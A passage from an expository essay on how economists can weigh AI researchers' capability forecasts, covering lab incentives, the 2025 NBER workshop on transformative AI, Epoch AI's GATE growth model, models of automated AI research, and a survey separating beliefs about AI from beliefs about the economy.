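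Outsiders cannot check most of the reasons for this conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. An economist who uses the figure therefore has to trust METR's judgment, much as readers of a company's accounts trust an auditor. Economists did not have to trust climate scientists in this way, because anyone could inspect their models.

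Laboratories also gain from high expectations. Anthropic sold shares to the public in late 2026, and investors pay more for a company if they expect its product to transform research soon. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. This statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, because a company can be sued for misleading investors. It was also probably not an exaggeration, since Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

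Financial interest does not always push in the same direction. A laboratory may prefer to play down a dangerous ability that would attract regulators. Guessing at a company's motives can also lead to forecasting errors. Some of Epoch AI's 421 forecasters assumed that laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking tests, which helps explain why their forecast was 20 points too low.

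Who works at a laboratory also biases its forecasts, even if everyone there is honest. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and those who stop expecting this are more likely to leave. Surveys of published researchers, by contrast, underrepresent people in industry. In the 2023 survey, they were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher, so the results give little weight to those who had seen unreleased models.

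Economists can use sources without a financial interest. In *Economists, mobilize*, METR researcher joelbkr points out that some forecasters with good records who expect rapid progress have no explicit monetary incentive. METR was not paid for its test of Mythos 5.2, although Anthropic could review and edit the text. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

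Independent forecasters have no financial stake in the answer, but they are still self-selected. Half of the 421 forecasters expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, which is far from typical even among AI researchers. Their good results for 2025 don't show that they are right about 2030, because those who expected such machines by then forecast the year's test scores about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy likewise showed no connection with beliefs about long-run risk. A good one-year record is a reason to trust someone's one-year forecasts, but growth models usually need forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead.

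### When the prediction is about jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Only part of this claim is about AI, but many people treated it as one more forecast from an AI expert.

Suppose entry-level office jobs employ 15 percent of the American labour force (an invented figure), and AI becomes able to do half of that work. If every firm adopts it and lays off the workers it replaces, 7.5 percent of the labour force loses its jobs. Unemployment then rises from about 4 percent to 11.5 percent if none of these workers finds another job, but only to 6.5 percent if two-thirds of them do. If firms take ten years to adopt the technology, unemployment may hardly rise, because young people can choose other careers in the meantime.

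Amodei knows more than almost any economist about whether AI will be able to do the work. But running an AI laboratory gives him no comparable knowledge of how quickly firms dismiss staff or where those people go next, and the unemployment figure depends mostly on these two things. Hinton's advice about radiologists had the same weakness. The five years have not passed, so Amodei may turn out to be right. But his record on coding, good or bad, is no evidence about unemployment, and an economist can accept his view of the technology while rejecting his forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment.

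## The 2025 NBER workshop and the argument over deference

In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large American network of academic economists, held a two-day workshop at Stanford. The organisers, Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, asked a group of fellow economists to assume that very capable AI will exist and work out its consequences. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft supported the workshop, according to NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025). The papers became a volume of sixteen chapters.

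Brynjolfsson opened the workshop by asking everyone to "suspend disbelief", according to Agrawal and colleagues' introduction to the volume. He told the authors to assume something like Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of AI systems that match or surpass the smartest people at nearly every kind of thinking and work 10 to 100 times as fast. Each author would then ask what this meant for one subject, such as taxes or wages. The authors didn't have to believe Amodei, because the organisers wanted conditional forecasts and claimed only that the scenario had a "non-zero probability".

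### What the economists wrote

Cunningham, who now works at METR, reported afterwards that about half of the papers in effect analysed the AI that already existed. The chapter summaries in the introduction roughly support his estimate, though other readers might classify a chapter or two differently in the table below.

| AI that the argument needs | Subjects of the chapters |
|---|---|
| Far stronger than today's (8 chapters) | Genius-level AI in knowledge work; bottlenecks in research; how firms organise when intelligence is abundant; wages after artificial general intelligence (AGI); finding meaning without jobs; central planning; taxation; spending on AI safety |
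| Either (3) | Market power of AI suppliers; institutions for AI agents; AI agents that trade on people's behalf |
| Today's would do (5) | Economic statistics; workers' ability to change jobs; software that helps people choose; algorithms in science; the quality of public information |

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, did what the organisers asked. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is then

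*X* = *L* + *Q* / *α*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power devoted to that work, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. If *α* is 1,000 for an hour of bookkeeping, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more per hour than 1,000 units of computing cost. In the long run wages therefore stay above zero but have a ceiling. Output grows as fast as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards nothing.

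The model contains no dates. Restrepo puts the economy's present computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. If replacing one person took 10¹⁶, matching eight billion people would take 80,000 times today's capacity, and until then labour could still earn more than half of all income. Whether that point is fifteen or a hundred years away depends on computing power and *α*, which Restrepo doesn't forecast. He discloses that he sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, Amodei's company, but this matters little for the algebra, which anyone can check.

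Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, considered only existing AI. They scored 356 American occupations on how well workers could cope with losing their jobs, using savings, age, transferable skills and the density of the local labour market, and compared the scores with the exposure ratings that OpenAI's researchers produced in 2023. About 6.1 million people, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, were both highly exposed and badly placed to adapt. A government could use that result now. But the calculation leaves out the country of geniuses scenario, and Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that skills that transfer well today might not if AI made them redundant in many occupations at once.

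According to Cunningham, participants gave four reasons for focusing on existing AI. Some doubted that AI would progress so far. Others thought it more useful to study AI that people already use, or found the theory of all-capable AI less interesting. Some were afraid of seeming credulous.

Doubting a scenario is a poor reason to refuse to estimate its effects. Nordhaus's respondents estimated the damage from 6°C of warming by 2090 without having to expect it. A better reason is that the estimate may not be useful, since Manning and Aguirre had data on real workers and nobody has data on a country of geniuses. The complaint about theory also has some merit. In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, output ends up as a constant multiplied by computing power, with human labour counted as a little extra computing, so economists who study how to allocate scarce skills would have less to do.

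Economists' fear of seeming credulous biases what they publish, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Concern for their reputation may lead academics to make lower forecasts, just as interest in its share price may lead a laboratory to make higher ones. A count of published papers will therefore probably underestimate how many economists take forecasts of rapid AI progress seriously.

### The case for deference

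The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that economists who dismiss human-level AI have already relied on AI experts, whether or not they realise it. Whether anyone can build it by a given date is a technical question that economists aren't trained to answer. AI researchers disagree about it, so an economist who says human-level AI obviously won't arrive has sided with one group of AI experts against another, and ought to admit this and defend the choice.

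Byrnes adds that anyone who rules it out for 30 years or more is siding with a dwindling minority. Whether that is a minority view depends on the question. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast reached a 50% chance well within 30 years for machines that beat people at every task, but not until the 22nd century for machines that do so in every occupation.

Byrnes mainly objects to economists who never consider that human-level AI might be possible. They know that economies don't grow by 30 percent a year and that automation has not made human labour worthless, so they conclude that a technology with those effects must be a fantasy. Byrnes thinks this reasoning is backwards. If human-level AI is possible, past economies are a poor guide to an economy that has it, because none of them had machines that could do everything workers do, including starting companies and inventing better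 machines.

Byrnes is right that a steady growth record is weak evidence about what engineers can build. It is better evidence about how inventions affect growth, since growth stayed near 2 percent a year through electrification and the spread of computers. An economist can therefore accept the technical forecast in full and still expect bottlenecks to hold growth to 4 percent, without taking a side in the dispute among AI researchers. Byrnes's argument doesn't rebut economists who accept that the AI will be built but doubt that it will have the predicted effects.

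Some economists who replied to Byrnes thought he was uncharitable. One argued that economists understand the idea of human-level AI well but, like most academics in other fields, don't expect it within about ten years. Byrnes answered that ten years is the wrong test. He said that governments and scientists plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100, and that if economists really expected superhuman AI in 2060, they would give it a prominent place in their long-run work too. This is a strong answer, because the climate-economy model DICE runs well past 2100 but has no scenario in which machines do most of the work.

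### Which experts?

An economist who agrees to defer to AI researchers still has to choose which ones, and agreeing to defer doesn't help with that choice. As an invented example, suppose one group puts the probability of AGI within ten years at 50 percent and another puts it at 5 percent, and that growth would be 20 percent a year with AGI and 2 percent without it. Expected growth is then 11 percent if the economist trusts the first group, 2.9 percent if they trust the second, and about 7 percent if they average the two. The choice of experts changes the forecast here more than most disputes among economists do.

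The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that an outsider can use to judge an expert: the quality of the expert's arguments and replies to objections, agreement from other experts, credentials, possible interests or biases, and past accuracy. He thought past accuracy might be the best of these, because outsiders can often check a prediction they could not have made, such as the date of an eclipse.

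Economists can learn a fair amount from the track record of AI forecasts about how far to trust predictions for the next year or two, but almost nothing about predictions for 2040. The people who know the newest models best also work for the companies that sell them. Goldman pointed out that extra experts add evidence only if they reached their view at least partly independently. People who forecast AI often read the same graphs and one another's essays, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. An economist who applied Goldman's tests would discount some forecasts heavily, but wouldn't get a single probability to put into a growth model.

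Economists could instead discount grand claims in general. One of Byrnes's critics calls this a healthy habit that makes economists right more often than not. That has held for claims about jobs, such as Hinton's about radiologists. Doubters have done worse on claims about what AI can do. For example, AI researchers predicted that AI would solve a famous mathematics problem decades later than it did.

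A recent example is *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's (2025) comment on Restrepo's chapter. They noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was 16 percent, against 62 percent for the average person. Because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, they thought matching people on such tasks might take vastly more of it, which could "greatly postpone AGI". By late 2026 the best AI systems had passed the average person's score.

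Their doubts about cost have held up better. Performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. If chips stop getting cheaper, a task that AI can do may remain cheaper for a person to do. Economists could reasonably have accepted one of the three researchers' arguments and rejected the other.

### Saying what the AI can do

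Cunningham sees a more basic obstacle. AI researchers have to specify the capability they are forecasting, and the available descriptions tend to be either too vague or too narrow. "Human-level AI" is too vague, because two economists can picture different machines and calculate different growth rates without noticing. Everyone can agree on when AI reaches a given benchmark score, such as one on ARC-AGI-2, but the score is too narrow to imply anything about wages.

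| Description | Could people agree on when AI reaches it? | Could an economist calculate with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | No, since people disagree about what it means | No |
| Country of geniuses in a data center | Only roughly | After adding assumptions about cost and physical work |
| A set score on ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | No |
| LEAP's definition of AGI | Perhaps, after testing AI in every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes, for office work |
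| Restrepo's definition of AGI | Only by measuring *α* for every kind of work | Yes |

The descriptions of AI capability that economists can use are very hard for researchers to test. METR's time horizon is easier to test and partly useful to economists, because they understand hours of skilled work, but its tasks are mostly software.

Even at the workshop, where the organisers supplied a description of AI, economists had to add their own assumptions about what it could do. Amodei's geniuses do cognitive work, but Restrepo needed AI that could do all work. He therefore assumed that computers could also control machines, and that enough computing power could make up for the missing "human touch" of a therapist. Thompson and colleagues objected that no amount of computing can replace an athlete, because spectators care about human struggle. They proposed a looser definition, under which AI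 only has to be able to do enough kinds of work for output to grow without limit.

Both definitions are sensible, but neither came from an AI researcher. AI researchers might meet the looser one decades before the stricter one, or never meet the stricter one. An economist who asks them when AGI will arrive and puts the answer into Restrepo's model could therefore be using a date for a different definition of AGI. Economists and AI researchers would have to write the definition together to avoid this error, because better forecasting would not remove it. The definition would probably have to cover cost, reliability and physical work.

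### Economists who study the technology

Joel Becker, a METR researcher who writes as joelbkr, wants economists to help forecast AI capabilities. He thinks they should work on how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, whether something like superintelligence would soon follow, and how governments should respond. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets economists nine "Grand Challenges", including growth, income distribution and safety risks, but none is to predict the technology itself.

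Becker expects economists to reply that they have nothing to contribute on these questions, and thinks they are wrong. His list of useful projects includes:

- randomised trials of how much AI speeds up real technical work;
- repeated surveys of technical workers' productivity;
- contests in which people and AI attempt the same open-ended tasks and experts judge the results;
- theory that explains what a measured speed-up implies for the pace of AI research;
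- working out which data would be most informative to request from AI companies.

Most of these are ordinary economics applied to an unusual industry. Suppose programming takes 40 percent of an AI researcher's time and AI makes it five times as fast (invented figures). The whole job then takes 68 percent of its former time, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Reporting the fivefold gain as the speed-up in research ignores the bottlenecks, which economists have plenty of practice noticing. Byrnes is right that economics can't settle whether a given method will produce human-level AI, but once AI helps with the research, the pace of progress is partly a question about productivity.

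Becker also wants economists to drop much of their current work. He regards studies of "yesterday's AI" as a distraction, and thinks questions about labour and diffusion are central only so far as they affect what the leading AI companies can produce. This follows if superintelligence is a few years away. If it isn't, economists who took his advice would have needlessly neglected the clerical workers in Manning and Aguirre's chapter. His appeal is more persuasive as a case for moving some economists to the questions he favours than for moving most of them.

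Becker rests part of his case on an argument from his colleague Cunningham, who thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will surpass people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Cunningham thinks economists should therefore treat AI as urgently as they would a world war or COVID. Becker tells economists to accept the risk that colleagues will think them cranks, and says some tenured professors at leading departments privately agree with him. If so, more economists speaking openly would reduce the fear of seeming credulous that Cunningham found at the workshop.

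### "We Must Act Now"

Many economists did speak openly ten months after the workshop. The volume makes no policy recommendations because NBER rules exclude them, but its three editors joined Cunningham in organising a public statement. They released it on 13 July 2026 with more than 200 signatures, including 16 from Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, it had nearly 2,000 signatures.

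The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* names Acemoglu, Ben Bernanke, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz among the laureates who signed. AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also signed. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counts ten signers affiliated with Anthropic and six with OpenAI. Korinek, one of the organisers, was on leave at Anthropic at the time.

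The signers agree that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They also say economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand this transformation and "steer" AI to complement people. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the statement's broad support to its "tight and vague" wording.

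The statement commits its signers to little about AI capability. Someone could sign it while giving radically more powerful AI a 5 percent chance or a 95 percent chance, and without saying what "radically more powerful" means. The signers have agreed that the possibility deserves attention, but they have not adopted anyone's forecast.

Even this is a change of emphasis for Acemoglu, whose published ten-year productivity estimate leaves out any improvement in AI. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since he could think radical progress is possible but unlikely, though his estimate gives it no weight. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told *Fortune* recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption. But his main reason for signing was the call to steer AI, and he signed only after helping to revise the text.

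Most of the critics objected to that call, not to the claim about capability. Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, writes in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that he would have used a stronger verb than "may". But he doesn't believe AI will cause an unprecedented transformation of the economy by 2030, and he opposes building new controls before anyone knows what the effects are. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made a similar complaint, and said he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. McAfee rejects the call even though he accepts a stronger claim about capability than the statement makes, so agreement on capability would not have settled this dispute.

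The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* (2026) that steering is impossible because inventors can't tell whether their inventions will replace workers or assist them. He cites Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists, and notes that American employment rates for people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about where they were before ChatGPT. The employment figures are weak evidence about AI that doesn't exist yet. His point about inventors is stronger, and it also applies to economists.

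The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *on the strategic function of anodyne statements*, calls the text "substance-free", a request for research funding that also helps AI companies keep up excitement about their products. He thinks no academic economist would deny that AI might keep improving and might affect the economy. The text people signed makes a stronger claim than that, and his view is hard to reconcile with a workshop where about half the papers covered only existing AI even after the organisers had asked for more.

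The economic historian Brad DeLong, who republished Smith's essay as *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, might have signed the statement if someone had asked him. He isn't convinced that the change will take ten years rather than the thirty he considers normal for a wave of new technology, and he finds it odd to "act" in order to understand. He thinks economists have had most of the right questions since David Ricardo wrote about machinery in the early 1800s: how far prices will fall, how much more people will then buy, how much labour each unit will still need, and who will lose their jobs. But he doesn't think economists or anyone else yet know "what these technologies will actually be able to do".

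## GATE: one model for AI development and the economy

A team that models AI development and the economy together doesn't need a finished capability forecast. Epoch AI tried this in March 2025 with GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. "Endogenous" means the model calculates the pace of AI progress itself. Ege Erdil began the project, and Epoch AI also credits Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, with refining its economics. Like DICE, GATE is an integrated assessment model, but it models AI instead of the climate.

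### From investment to automated work

The first part of the model turns money into *effective compute*, the amount of computing available for AI after adjusting for better software:

*C* = *Q* × *S*

Here *Q* is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and *S* is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the operations, *S* doubles, and the existing chips count as twice as many. Research spending, *R*, raises software efficiency:

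growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *S*^(−*φ*) × *R*^*λ*

The exponent *λ* measures how much extra spending helps, and *φ* measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better. The constant *θ* is set so that the equation fits past progress. A second equation of the same form covers chip design. Better software speeds up every chip already in use, but a better design helps only new chips.

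In GATE, expanding computing capacity quickly is expensive. At the default settings, adding as much capacity in one year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price, and adding twice as much costs 39 times.

The second part converts effective compute into the share of work that AI can do. Training an AI system that can do every task takes 10^36.5 operations by default, about 60 billion times as many as the largest training run at the start of 2025. AI can do 10 percent of tasks at first, and that share starts to rise at about 10^30.6 operations. From there to full automation, the automated share *f* is

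*f* = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ *C*ₜ − 30.6) / 5.9

where *C*ₜ is the effective compute used for training. Every tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. Letting a system work longer on a task can replace some of the training, so in practice a run of about 10^34 operations is enough for full automation.

Production comes third. Output is *Y* = *A* × *E*^0.65 × *K*^0.35, where *K* is capital, *A* is a constant, and *E* is the combined work of people and AI. Within *E*, the tasks AI can't do act as bottlenecks. If AI labour were unlimited on a share *f* of tasks, and people moved to the remaining tasks, *E* would be at most (1 − *f*)^(−2.54) times what people could do alone. That limit is 2.5 times at 30 percent automation, 5.8 times at 50 percent and about 350 times at 90 percent. The bottlenecks therefore limit early gains severely but weaken quickly as automation increases.

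Finally, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. The planner also decides how to split computing between training new AI systems and running existing ones. As in DICE, the planner aims to maximize well-being over time. The investment chosen each year determines the next year's effective compute.

Although nobody hands over a finished forecast, the team still had to take individual numbers from both fields.

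| Assumption | Default | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for full automation | 10^36.5 operations | Cotra's 2020 comparison of AI training with the human brain and evolution |
| Largest training run, start of 2025 | 5 × 10^25 operations | Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10 percent | Spending on computing, and a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo |
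| How steeply the cost of adding chips rises | Roughly with the fourth power | The modellers' judgment of the chip supply chain |
| How easily one task replaces another | *ρ* = −0.65, where lower means less easily | Economists' published estimates |
| Discount rate | 5 percent a year | Rates in use in developed countries |

### What the default run gives

According to Cunningham's summary of *GATE*, full automation arrives in 2034, and by then world output has grown tenfold, or about 29 percent a year from 2025. "Full automation" means that AI can do every task, whether or not firms use it for all of them. Epoch AI's launch announcement for *GATE* is less precise. It describes growth of two to 20 times the usual 3 percent, and enough computing to automate most tasks within two decades even on conservative assumptions.

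Cunningham adds that wages rise dramatically and then collapse some time after full automation. This fits the production equation, since human work is scarce and valuable while some tasks require it. But the technical paper on *GATE* lists wages, prices and interest rates among the things the model's first version can't calculate, so the wage path is at best an inference from the model.

In GATE, economic growth accelerates sharply well before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent a year at 50 to 70 percent automation. This surprised them, and they call the default run's 23 percent growth in the world economy in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own expectations,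 and considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers.

### Why a date for AI contains an economic forecast

Investors pay for more computing only if they expect a return, so anyone who predicts what AI will be able to do in 2035 is assuming something about how much AI will earn before then, even if they never mention money.

Suppose AI companies spend $400 billion a year on computing and double that every year, while better chips and software also double what each dollar buys every year (the growth rates are invented). Effective compute then quadruples every year. Starting from the point where automation picks up, GATE's formula gives full automation in ten years. By then the companies would be spending about $410 trillion a year, almost four times present world output. An economist who accepts the ten-year date cannot consistently forecast 3 percent growth, because an economy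 growing that slowly could not pay for the computing.

Now suppose returns disappoint, and after three years investors refuse to spend more than $3.2 trillion a year, while chips and software keep improving as before. Effective compute then only doubles each year. After ten years AI can do 69 percent of tasks instead of all of them, and full automation takes about 17 years. If an economist had simply used the AI researchers' original date, the economist's model would still have full automation in year ten, however poor the returns. In GATE the delay would be even longer, because lower investment also slows research on chips and software.

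A comparison with an older forecast supports the same conclusion. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that Cotra's 2020 report, which supplied GATE's compute requirement, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. GATE uses the same requirement, but its date is 16 years earlier. The two define their endpoints differently, but much of the gap probably comes from how heavily GATE's planner invests.

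### The planner's spending and actual spending

GATE's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their plans for 2026, as listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), add up to at most $740 billion, which is rapid growth but still less than 1 percent of world output. These totals cover only four companies and include projects unrelated to AI, but neither problem could explain why GATE's figure for 2025 is about sixty times what the companies spent.

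The planner spends so much because reaching full automation even a few years sooner would be extremely valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho argue that AI could capture much of that sum. Real companies can't expect to keep all the benefits of their research, but accounting for this barely changes the model's investment in 2025. Investors' doubts have a larger effect. When the modellers added a 50 percent chance that AI would never do more than 30 percent of tasks, investment fell to 15 percent of output, which is still about 40 times actual spending.

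Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see a flaw in the model. A flaw seems at least as likely. Investors may give full automation a far lower probability than 50 percent, or they may expect regulation, taxes or expensive robots to reduce their returns. We can't tell from the gap which half of the model is wrong, because a mistake about either AI or the economy would make the planner spend too much. But the gap undermines the 2034 date, which depends on investment that hasn't happened. The shortfall in computing is smaller than the shortfall in spending, because costs rise so steeply that sixty times the money buys far less than sixty times the chips.

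The test of investors' doubts also leaves out the case in which the doubters are right. Suppose investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it will stop at 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it will automate all of them. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the model drops the first possibility and raises the other two to 60 and 40 percent. But AI in the model always ends up automating the highest share that investors considered possible. Investors in GATE can therefore be too cautious, but they can't invest heavily in full automation and then find that it never happens. A user can set a lower ceiling for everyone, but then nobody in the model expects full automation.

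### Criticism from economists and AI researchers

Epoch AI asked people from both fields to review the model and published their comments. The economist Ben Golub praised its treatment of AI development, which he expects to become a benchmark for economists. His main worry was that the model uses a fixed number, *ρ*, to describe how human and AI work fit together. AI that does routine work today makes experienced staff more valuable, but later it might replace or supervise them, and a constant can't represent that change. He also called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and wanted more explanation of them. The model assumes high costs, so the objection is that the evidence for them is thin. Nobody knows whether a fourth-power rule would hold during an expansion larger than any the chip industry has attempted.

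The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the model was far too cautious. Its most aggressive preset, meant to represent the 95th percentile, was much slower than his median forecast. He thought the equations in effect ignore AI that is faster or better than people, including AI that could speed up research or the building of chip factories. GATE also holds total factor productivity constant, so AI in the model never leads to better medicines or engines. *GATE* acknowledges that this may make its growth estimates too low.

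The modellers acknowledge that their compute requirement is close to a guess. Their range runs from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, so the highest value is a hundred million times the lowest. The method behind the estimate has a mixed record. According to AI Futures Project, in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

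GATE also ranks all work from easy to hard, and AI automates it smoothly in that order as computing power grows. The model doesn't separate physical from mental work, although AI has progressed much faster on mental work. It doesn't require robots for physical work, so enough computing power alone can automate bricklaying. It also leaves out the creation of new kinds of work. The essay *On not feeling the AGI* objects most to the missing regulatory, legal and social frictions, since these may matter most if AI advances less dramatically.

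Potlogea and Ho reply that they tested several of the usual objections. They ran the model with a combination of weaker incentives for research, uncertain investors and workers who can never change tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and became explosive around full automation. They add that criticism comes from both directions, and that adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal would mean choosing the answer in advance.

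The test with all three changes is a good answer to the claim that bottlenecks between tasks are enough to rule out fast growth. It doesn't address doubts that AI will ever do every task, because the modellers assumed that it will. Golub and Greenblatt criticised the model from opposite sides, but they objected to different parts of it, so their criticisms don't show that the truth lies in between. Potlogea and Ho conclude only that nobody should be nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen.

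Joint models are also harder to check than a published forecast. GATE has more than forty adjustable numbers, and some combinations make the simulation unstable, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result still appears.

### When AI does the research

GATE treats research as something money buys and does not model who does it. Tom Davidson, whose earlier work supplied part of GATE's automation formula, took up that question with Anton Korinek, one of the organisers of the NBER workshop, and two others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the tools of growth economics to a subject that economists usually leave to AI researchers.

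Ideas get harder to find, so a fixed research effort produces ever slower progress. Automation can offset this through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research field helps the others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

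A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both loops matter. Suppose that, after allowing for diminishing returns, a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to a further 0.8 percent through the technological loop alone. That leads to another 0.64 percent, and so on, with the total never exceeding 5 percent. If the economic loop adds 0.3 percent to the first 0.8, the 1 percent improvement leads to a further 1.1 percent, then 1.21, and the improvements keep growing. An AI researcher who studied only the technological loop and an economist who studied only the economic loop would both predict that progress fades.

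The result depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much one field's progress helps another, how much research AI can do in each field, and how much output goes back into research. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent AI trends, AI does all software research and 5 percent of research tasks elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can do that, so infinite growth means only that the equations stop applying. Bottlenecks don't prevent this runaway growth in the model if automation spreads quickly enough. But the six years start when software research is fully automated, and METR doubted that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

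Models of this type usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this can't hold for the vast numbers of researchers that automation would create, because a project divides into only so many useful pieces. Its author still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

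Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves out the economic loop and asks whether AI software could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. This would require fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks. For each, Tadepalli estimates how many times it doubles when total research effort doubles, and both figures must be above 1. The estimate is 3.45 for the share of tasks, based partly on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for research per chip, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the speed at which algorithms become more efficient, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

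## Surveys that separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy

Models such as GATE connect AI progress to economic growth, but they can't show whether people disagree about AI progress or about its effect on growth. A survey can, if the same people answer separate questions about each. If economists expect modest growth because they expect weak AI, they could close most of the gap between their growth forecasts and AI researchers' by adopting the researchers' capability forecasts. Doing so would change little if economists would expect modest growth even from very strong AI.

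### Cunningham's claim

In 2025, Cunningham compiled growth forecasts and sorted the forecasters into "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists". Almost all the economists in his chart expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points a year to growth, while the insiders expect far more, in some cases 30, according to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", by which he meant that the two camps differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how well its services can replace human ones.

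Published papers give this claim some support. Karger and colleagues compare Acemoglu's low estimate with a review of growth theory by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, which allows for explosive growth. The economic reasoning in the two is largely compatible, but Acemoglu considers roughly the AI of 2024, while Trammell and Korinek consider AI that automates both production and research.

However, a published forecast covers only the AI that its author chose to consider. Acemoglu's paper doesn't show what growth he would expect if he accepted Trammell and Korinek's assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the split comes largely from different beliefs about the economy, because economists regard weak links as a serious limit on growth and AI optimists don't. He cites a paper by growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which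 output is about 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might not be detectable until after 2100.

### What the survey asked

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 think-tank researchers who work on AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

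Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. The table lists some of the examples they read.

| Type of work | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Autonomous researchers cut years of work to months or days |
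| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Surpasses every freelance software engineer |
| Physical work | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | Washes dishes as fast as people; drives anywhere people can | Helps in any home or factory in the world |

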